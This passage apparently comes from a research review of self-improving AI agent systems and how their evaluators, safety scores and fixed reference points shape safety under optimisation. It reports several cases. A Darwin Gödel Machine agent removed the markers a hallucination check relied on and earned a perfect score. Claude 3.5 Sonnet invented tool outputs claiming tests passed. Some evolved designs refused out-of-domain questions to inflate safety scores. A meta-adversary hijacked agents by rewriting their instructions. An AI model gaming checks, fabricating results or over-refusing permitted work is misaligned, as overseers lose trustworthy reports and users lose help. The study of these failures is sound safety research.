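*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) found no consistent decline in safety. Its meta agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starts from the same seven hand-made agents as Meta Agent Search and writes designs in which several copies of a model work together. In one experiment, it ran for 20 generations with accuracy on a single test as the only score. The researchers then gave the winning designs harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

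| Test used as the score | Best starting design on that test | AgentBreeder's winner | Meta Agent Search's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 31.2 | 39.4 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 17.8 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.6 | 43.8 | 61.0 |

The effect on safety was erratic, though Rosser and Foerster call it insignificant. AgentBreeder's designs were 8 and 40 points safer than the starting designs in two cases and 12 points less safe in the third. The Meta Agent Search designs, which also evolved without regard to safety, were safer in all three cases. Some of the apparent gains may be an artefact, because a design that answers everything with a single letter, as a multiple-choice test requires, could look safe without being useful. Rosser and Foerster give no helpfulness scores for these designs.

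The safety measurements may also be less stable than their error margins of three to five points suggest. One starting design, which assigns roles to its agents, gave safe answers to 18.0% of the requests in one experiment and unsafe answers to 46.4% in another that used the same benchmark. These figures add up to 64.4%, but they should add up to about 100%, as they roughly do for the other six starting designs.

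In a larger comparison, *SEABench* (2026) ran evolved and unevolved agents through 720 tests each. Evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for unevolved agents, but had significantly more safety failures. The benchmark rewrites its tasks to find versions that cause failures, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use. Having unevolved agents as a control makes this better evidence than a single before-and-after case.

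Safety can also decline when a system retrains the model itself. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at the start and around 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-training. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, so here too the decline slowed. A frozen model can't lose its refusals this way, although a workflow or a page of notes can still bypass them.

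### A perfect score from a disabled check

An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a clear case of score gaming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used, sometimes invented tool results when its input became very long. It would write out a command and its output as ordinary text, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers therefore ran the search again, this time with the goal of stopping the model from inventing tool results.

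The agent's code put markers in the record whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written, the check counted this as an imitation of a tool call. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three software tasks, for avoiding such imitations and then for using real tools throughout.

Over 150 iterations, the search produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 with real countermeasures, such as removing invented tool calls from the model's output. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. It had stopped adding the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect the underlying problem, which remained.

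The edit may not have been a deliberate trick. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a "structured format", an ordinary way to tidy up a program. Either way, the edit earned the agent a perfect score, which would have ranked it first. The archive keeps the code changes behind every agent, so the team could trace the score to the edit that removed the markers.

The team had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the agent could still edit the code containing the markers that the check depended on. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), whose agent also edits the program that runs it, keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify. It also recommends that people review evolved code before using it.

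This designer could rewrite itself, unlike those in the other studies of frozen models. But the team did not repeat the experiment with a fixed designer, and two modifications are too few to show anything building up over generations.

### Adding the missing property to the score

An obvious remedy is to include the omitted property in the score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA, 2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each agent is checked before it becomes the next designer.

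AgentBreeder has a "blue" mode that does something similar. It groups designs with similar code and, within each group, draws parents from the designs that no other design beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Rosser and Foerster report that safety rose by 79.4% on average. That figure matches a comparison between the design they selected in each run and the safest starting design, which gave safe answers to 40.8% of the harmful requests:

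| Capability test | Accuracy, safest starting design | Accuracy, selected design | Safe answers, selected design | Helpfulness, selected design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 79.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 30.8 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Safety more than doubled in two runs and rose by about a fifth in the third. The DROP design lost nine points on capability, although the team writes that capability stayed the same or improved. Unlike the capability-only mode, blue mode also gives the meta agent hand-written suggestions for making designs safer, such as adding an agent for ethical oversight. Part of the safety gain may come from these suggestions rather than from the new score.

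The new score could also be gamed. One design from the GPQA run gave safe answers to 95.2% of the harmful requests, but its helpfulness score was only 49.6%, compared with about 86% for the starting designs. Rosser and Foerster found that such designs could score well on safety by refusing any question outside their domain. They caught this with the helpfulness test, which wasn't part of the search, and excluded these designs when they picked the best ones.

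### A designer with an opponent

A fixed list of harmful requests covers only the attacks that someone has thought of. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, replace it with an opponent that looks for new attacks on every design. Their method builds on AFlow and works as follows:

1. A meta agent proposes a team of agents, with their instructions, tools and lines of communication.
2. The program runs the team on normal tasks, and a model rates the quality of the results from 1 to 5.
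3. A "meta-adversary" takes over one agent by rewriting its instructions. It makes 25 such attempts and learns from the most damaging ones.
4. Another judge rates the team's safety under each attack from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest.
5. The meta agent receives the five worst attacks along with the ratings, and changes the design.

After 25 rounds, the program returns the design with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack. The starting designs already had common protections, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. The table gives average safety in the five worst cases.

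| Task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing software | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

MaMa's designs often require one agent to request a risky action, another to draft it and a third to approve it, so a single compromised agent can't do much.

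Nöther and colleagues also ran the same search without the adversary, scoring only quality. The resulting designs were similar in quality to MaMa's but less safe under attack in every environment. This is good evidence that the adversary helps. It doesn't show whether optimising quality alone made the designs less safe than they were at the start, because the team plots the best result so far at each step, which can't fall.

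The protection partly carried over to attacks the search hadn't used. When the adversary had to make a particular agent perform a given harmful action, it succeeded 17% of the time against MaMa's travel planner, compared with 56% against a planner with the common protections. When the attack came through text that a tool returned, success fell from 21% to under 1% for the travel planner, but only from 10.3% to 9.7% for the software team. For the software team, a simple instruction to treat marked text as data worked slightly better.

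Preparing for stronger opponents can reduce quality. When the search included three compromised agents instead of one, the personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety rating rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

### Robustness as one term in a sum

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAS*, train a small neural network to assemble designs from a set of building blocks, such as a reasoning step or a filter. The network learns from this reward:

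R = αu + ρr_ext + ηr_int − βc

Here u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the running cost. The term r_ext falls with each breach of the safeguards against outside attacks, and r_int falls with each internal failure, such as stopping too early. The Greek letters are weights that the team sets in advance. So training changes the designer but can't change the reward or how the designer learns.

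The test measures how much accuracy a design loses when an attacker interferes with its input, memory, tools or messages. Averaged over four benchmarks, AutoRAS lost 2.1 percentage points and a single model call lost 7.6. The automated designers AFlow and MaAS lost 14.3 and 18.4, but three others, GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and G-Designer, lost only 5.5 to 6.5. Automated design without a robustness term therefore doesn't always make a system more fragile. AFlow was also still more accurate under attack than the single call, at 57.3% against 50.4%, because it was much more accurate without an attack.

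Removing r_ext from the reward tests more directly whether scoring the property protects it. Without it, accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 76.5% under attack and by less than two points without an attack. On a set of maths problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points under attack and 0.6 without one. Setting the robustness weights too high lowered accuracy because the designs became overly defensive.

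Yue and colleagues also tested stronger attacks that the designer hadn't seen in training and reported only a mild loss. They limit their claim to the kinds of threat they evaluated and don't claim "immunity to all possible attacks".

### Properties that nobody listed

A score protects only the properties it includes, and sometimes a requirement doesn't exist yet when the search begins. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind hyperagents, tested this case in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using an unchanged copy of each original program as a control.

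One of their programs checks for permission before every protected action. To save money, an edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited version passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone higher up can withdraw without changing the token. After a withdrawal, the edited program keeps acting without permission, while the original remains correct because it checks every time.

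Zhang and colleagues had three language models optimise such programs in 72 runs, with full safety tests from the start. After four generations, they introduced a new rule of this kind. Under that rule, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended not to do work that was allowed, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the unedited originals also stayed correct, so the failures came from the optimisation, not from harder conditions. The editing models stayed fixed throughout, and the team left for future work the case where editors evolve along with the programs.

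New tests revealed the problem, but the search didn't always use their results. In another 48 runs, the team used the archive and selection code of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the selection code kept ranking agents by their old scores, 22 runs were still using an unsafe program after 100 edits, although all 22 of their archives contained a correct alternative. In a comparison over 60 edits, no programs were unsafe on the expanded tests when the stored scores were updated. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the old scores were kept.

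Optimisation was still beneficial with these checks in place. In another experiment with 288 sets of matched runs, programs that had to pass the full tests from the start were all correct at the end and, on average, cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if a program is used only briefly.

The success of repairs also depended on which version the model edited. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave the models six generations to fix them, with the same tests and feedback. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

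## Which reference points stay fixed, and what happens when one is released

The unchanged originals gave those repairs a starting point that the optimisation couldn't alter. All the self-modifying systems described so far keep some parts "fixed", meaning that the search can't change them during a run. The table compares five of these systems.

| Part of the loop | Promptbreeder | Meta Agent Search | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
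|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or code that does the task | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Operator | Mutation-prompts and temperature editable, the rest fixed | Fixed | Editable | Agent editable, o1's diagnosis prompt fixed | Editable |
| What rewrites the operator | Fixed (H) | Nothing | Editable (same program) | Partly editable (same agent, with o1) | Editable (same program) |
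| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed | Latest improver always continues, but picks its own drafts | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Budget | Fixed | Number of rounds fixed | Fixed limits, which a few programs bypassed | Number of rounds fixed | Number of rounds and time per round fixed |

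The evaluator, the task data and the model are fixed in every column. The systems differ in how freely they can produce candidates, but not in what counts as success. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder "invents new ways of generating mutants" but relies on one scoring function supplied from outside.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the evaluator and similar parts of hyperagents fixed: safety, preventing agents from gaming the evaluation, and keeping runs comparable.

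The model is fixed for a single run, but not necessarily for longer. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) wanted to compare their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose modifications were written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version had been deprecated, so they used GPT-5 mini. The two models score similarly on Polyglot (32.0% for Claude and 34.7% for GPT-5 mini), but they may rewrite code differently.

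### Letting hyperagents choose the parents

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues made parent selection editable. Their usual hand-written rule resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it compares each agent's score with the average of the three highest scores so far instead of with 0.5. The formula is fixed, but this average rises as the archive improves. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the factor that weights an agent scoring 0.5 in the draw falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

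In the experiment, the search began by picking parents at random. The agent most recently added to the archive supplied the rule for choosing the next parent, and agents could rewrite that rule along with the rest of their code. The table shows test scores from five runs of each version, averaged over paper review and robotics.

| Parent selection | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
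| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The starting agent scored 0.030. None of the differences between the three versions is statistically significant, so the experiment does not clearly show whether releasing the rule helped or hurt. No run started with the hand-written rule and let the agents edit it, which would have tested more directly whether they could improve it or would spoil it.

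Even the random rule did far better than the earlier runs without an archive, so having old agents to return to evidently mattered more than choosing well among them.

In all five editable runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of Upper Confidence Bound, a standard rule that adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. The bonus was

c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

where N is the number of children in the whole archive, n is the number this agent has, and c is a weight. Suppose N is 50, the best agent has a score of 1 and nine children, and the worst has a score of 0 and no children. With c = 1, the worst agent wins by 1.98 to 1.63. With c = 0.5, the best one wins by 1.31 to 0.99. Later rules added bonuses for diversity, recency and top scores. Zhang and colleagues think that the added complexity and sensitivity kept these rules from beating the hand-written one.

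An editable selection rule also gives drift another way to spread. A child inherits its parent's rule, so a rule that favours agents carrying it can become common without raising the score. A bonus for recent agents might do this, because they are more likely to carry the current rule. The bonus would also make the search less likely to return to an early agent, and such a return is one of the few things that can undo drift in an archive. Zhang and colleagues don't report either effect, but they don't seem to have looked for either one.

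Fu and colleagues relaxed parent selection without making the rule editable. Their system, SIFT, uses a language model to compare each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, without showing it the test tasks or results. The program turns the wins and losses into a ranking and combines it with the agents' test scores to pick parents. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while running an agent on 50 tasks costs $6. With o3-mini solving the tasks, the best agent scored 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 modifications, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80 modifications, though a different model wrote them. If the comparisons favour attractive but useless code, they can waste part of the search, but the fixed tests still determine the agent's measured accuracy.

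### An evaluator that evolves

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve too. Its name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each entry in the system's archive is a workspace containing an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges such work and a meta agent that can edit everything in the workspace. Only the program that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed.

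For coding, where the evaluator is a code reviewer, the search works as follows:

1. The program freezes one reviewer for a period called an epoch. That reviewer grades every coder's work.
2. Meanwhile the search produces new reviewers and tests them on examples for which the correct verdict is known.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over if it has done better on those examples. The old one stays if there is a tie.
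4. After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. The new reviewer grades old work again when the search needs a score for it.

The search can replace the reviewer, but the new reviewer must agree with a fixed set of known verdicts better than the old one did. These verdicts are public records of accepted and rejected changes for code, conference decisions for research papers, and human experts' grades for mathematical proofs.

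The program compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. The estimate is the fifth percentile of a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each accuracy is given the evaluator's right and wrong answers. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 examples gets about 0.73, while one that is right on 9 of 10 gets only about 0.64, so it can't take over after a short lucky streak.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy a replacement can lose. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. Then

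Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the program keeps each estimate and always picks the highest, the winning estimate never falls, so even a long series of replacements can lower accuracy on the anchor by no more than 2η in total. If each evaluator instead judged its successor, small errors could compound. The limit applies only to accuracy on the anchor, so the evaluator could still change in other ways.

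Deleting old scores when a reviewer is replaced is also important. Without deletion, the rankings of agents before and after a replacement were almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.90. The old reviewer's verdicts would therefore have continued to guide the search.

### Results with an evolving evaluator

The clearest results come from coding, because the benchmark's own tests stayed in use and the reviewer only added a second signal. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the evolving system's best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the comparison system's best coder. The comparison system combined hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and kept its evaluator fixed. Both coders used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which passed 68.8% with a basic agent program. The two coders' scores are consistent with a test set of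 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. On Polyglot, the evolving system scored 71.7% against 69.9% and used roughly 26% to 42% fewer tokens on the search.

The reviewer is not independent of the coder, because the two share code. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed this shared code, and on Polyglot 90% did. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, since one edit can improve both. But a flaw in the shared code could also affect both, and the reviewer might then miss the mistakes that the coder makes. For coding, the tests would probably catch many of them.

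No such tests exist for research papers, so the system evolved writers to satisfy the current reviewer. Four automatic reviewers then judged the papers, and the table gives the percentage that each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Best writer from evolving-evaluator search |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, from Sakana | 1 | 5 |
| From the hyperagents experiments | 12 | 40 |
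| From the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 86 |
| From the evolving-evaluator search | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

All four reviewers preferred the writer that had evolved with its reviewer. Leaving out that system's own reviewer barely changes the result, with this writer averaging 44% and its rival 26%. The better writer took about five times as many tokens to find, but another writer from the same run averaged 38.8% and took nearly the same number of tokens as the rival.

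These figures don't show that the papers are good. The same papers had an acceptance rate of 5% or 86% depending on the reviewer, and the team showed none of them to human reviewers.

### Where the anchor runs out

The conference decisions show whether a reviewer agrees with people about human-written papers, but in the search the reviewer is used to judge AI-written ones. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A reviewer can therefore match the conference decisions well and still be lenient towards AI-written papers.

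To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the AI ones, and was still 80% accurate on the human papers.

Conferences had accepted half of the human papers, so the new reviewer is strict. If the 32% and the 80% come from the same papers, it wrongly rejects about 38% of the papers that conferences accepted and wrongly accepts about 2% of the rest. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody measured. The extra reward counts any accepted AI paper as a mistake, whatever its quality. This may be a sensible precaution, but it is the designers' choice, and the anchor does not support it.

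In the proof results, evolving a grader and a prover together may have inflated the prover's score. Three automatic graders scored each proof from 0 to 7. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33, ahead of a hand-made prover at 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, its average was 4.03, slightly behind the hand-made prover's 4.08. These averages imply that its own grader gave it about 4.9, or 0.9 points more than the other two graders did. The same grader gave the hand-made prover almost the same score as the others did.

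This could mean that the prover learned to produce what its grader scores highly, although that grader was also the most accurate one tested on human-graded proofs. The error margins imply only about 20 proofs per prover, so the result could also be due to chance. The evolved prover earned full marks less often than the hand-made one (48.3% versus 55.0%).

Iacob and colleagues also changed the task data. In the robotics task from the hyperagents experiments, they put increasingly large obstacles in the walking robot's path. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped in the final test, compared with three of five without, and the average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. People designed the obstacles in advance, so the search couldn't make its own tasks easier.

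### Standards that hyperagents wrote for themselves

A system can develop its own standards even when its evaluator is fixed. In the paper review runs, some hyperagents wrote code that counted how often the reviewer accepted and rejected papers. If nearly all the decisions were the same, the code added a warning to the meta agent's instructions for the next change. In one case, the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the check and a correction, its decisions were more balanced and its accuracy rose to 63%.

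This was an improvement by the fixed evaluator's standard. The check also gave the meta agent more useful information than the score, because the 99% acceptance rate points to one of the many possible causes of 49% accuracy.

Hyperagents also set numerical targets. After another reviewer became too lenient, a meta agent planned for it to reject 55% to 65% of papers, and wrote a rule to accept about 40% and reject about 60%. The notes from that run include acceptance rates and the share of good and bad papers that each reviewer judged correctly. Together, these figures imply that about half the papers were acceptable, so the target was about ten points too strict.

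At 63% accuracy, a target that is off by ten points does little damage, and some strictness may have helped. But a reviewer that met the target exactly would get at least 10% of its decisions wrong, however well it could tell good papers from bad. A reviewer could also meet the target by rejecting 60% of papers at random, and would then be right only half the time. In both cases the fixed evaluator would still show the errors, provided the meta agent gave more weight to accuracy than to its own target.

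The published prompt of the best maths grader has similar targets. It describes the second-highest grade as rare, at about 5% of solutions. The results on the full benchmark imply that human experts gave that grade to 162 solutions, or about 16%. The evolved grader still used the grade correctly more often than the hand-made grader it started from, so the inaccurate 5% figure didn't cancel out the other improvements.

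Targets like these become more harmful when the data change. If a later set of papers contained far fewer good ones, a memory file that recommends accepting 40% would push the reviewer to accept bad papers. The bias checks are editable too, so a later meta agent could remove one or raise its warning threshold. The score might not change until the reviewer next became one-sided.

Zhang and colleagues recommend "periodically refreshed evaluation protocols", because agents can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a test that never changes. Refreshing the tests makes old and new scores harder to compare, so designers can score the same agents on both the old and new tests for a while.

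### Does control weaken?

The worry about editable optimisers can be put as an argument:

1. Designers need fixed points to predict what a system will do and to correct it.
2. Making the operator editable removes some of those points.
3. Nothing replaces them.
4. So designers lose some control.

Fixed reference points are more clearly necessary for correction than for prediction. Correcting a reviewer requires correct decisions to compare its own with. Prediction is difficult even when the operator is fixed because, as Gurkan and colleagues found, an instruction's wording is a poor guide to its effects. Designers can at least run a fixed operator many times and measure what it tends to do, but those measurements may no longer apply once it can rewrite itself.

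Designers can make an operator editable and still keep the original. Zhang and colleagues kept the first meta agent and used it to check whether the evolved ones had become better designers. An archive makes such comparisons easy. Designers do lose the assurance that the operator now in use still behaves like the one they tested, but they can regain some of that assurance by testing it again.

Lost fixed points can be replaced. The Red Queen Gödel Machine gives up a fixed evaluator but keeps a fixed set of human verdicts. Success-story checkpoints and proofs are other substitutes, though each has limits. Someone has to supply these replacements, and the human verdicts have to cover the property in question.

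Zhang and colleagues reply to a related point that every real system has "some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, its execution environment and its objective. This is true, but a fixed point helps only with what it measures. Suppose a hand-written designer gives each new agent an instruction to ask the user before deleting files. If the designer becomes editable, a rewrite might remove the step that adds this instruction. The hardware, the model and the coding tests would be unchanged, and none of them would show that the instruction was missing. Zhang and colleagues also hope that future systems will be able to modify the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware, so this boundary may move.

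So the argument holds only for properties that the fixed operator kept in place and nothing else checks. An inventory like the table at the start of the section isn't enough to identify them. Designers also need to know, for each property they care about, which fixed part would reveal its loss.

### What a fixed layer can guarantee

The most general argument that something always stays fixed is mathematical. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies which problems a self-rewriting system could ever solve. Suppose a program with access to the system's outside information can carry out every step of its self-revision. If the system always stops with the right answer to a yes-or-no problem, then some program with access to the same information can also solve that problem.

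The proof treats the improver as data. One ordinary program can simulate the process, including every change the improver makes to itself, so the process can't solve any problem that ordinary programs with the same information can't solve. In particular, no amount of self-rewriting would let it decide, for every program with access to A, whether that program eventually stops.

The theorem assumes exact answers, deterministic steps and a full account of the information that enters from outside. It sets no limit on time or memory. Lu stresses that it does not limit practical improvement. It is also almost no help with control, because a program that asks before deleting files and one that doesn't are both ordinary programs, so a system can drift from one to the other without leaving C(A).

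Another of Lu's results is closer to what designers want. A learner has to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions, and it may rewrite its own method of choosing them. A guard that the learner can't edit checks each question. If earlier answers settle the question, the guard instead asks one from a list that people supplied.

In Lu's example, the inputs are whole numbers in binary. The hidden rule adds up some subset of the last three digits and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner queries 3 (011) and 5 (101), and the teacher returns 0 and 1. The learner's next query is 6 (110). Since 6 has a 1 exactly where 3 and 5 differ, every rule that fits the first two answers gives 1 for it. The guard therefore rejects the query and substitutes 1 (001). The teacher returns 1, and the only rule that fits all three answers is the one that adds the last two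 digits. With the guard in place, three answered queries are always enough to find the rule, however badly the learner rewrites its method.

Lu also ran simulations with 12 digits in which the common inputs changed partway through. A method that could no longer change settled the answers for an average of 9% of inputs while it was still asking questions, compared with 50% for one that kept revising itself and 53% for a simple hand-written method. All three finished without errors because they used the same guard. So here the fixed guard made self-revision safe, and self-revision affected only how quickly the learner progressed.

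The guarantee depends on a teacher who is never wrong and a list of questions that covers every possible rule. Lu proves that no general procedure with the same information can produce such a list for arbitrary programs. People can write one for three binary digits, but nobody has one for judging research papers or deciding which features of an agent to keep.

Some of the missing information may be known only to the designer. Lu considers a person who privately chooses one of two goals, where everything the system can observe is the same either way. No amount of self-revision can then guarantee that the system picks the right goal, although one truthful message from the person would identify it. Real goals are rarely this well hidden, since a model can infer a lot from instructions and its training data. But if a requirement appears in neither and the evaluator doesn't test for it, the system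 can't detect that it has drifted from that requirement.
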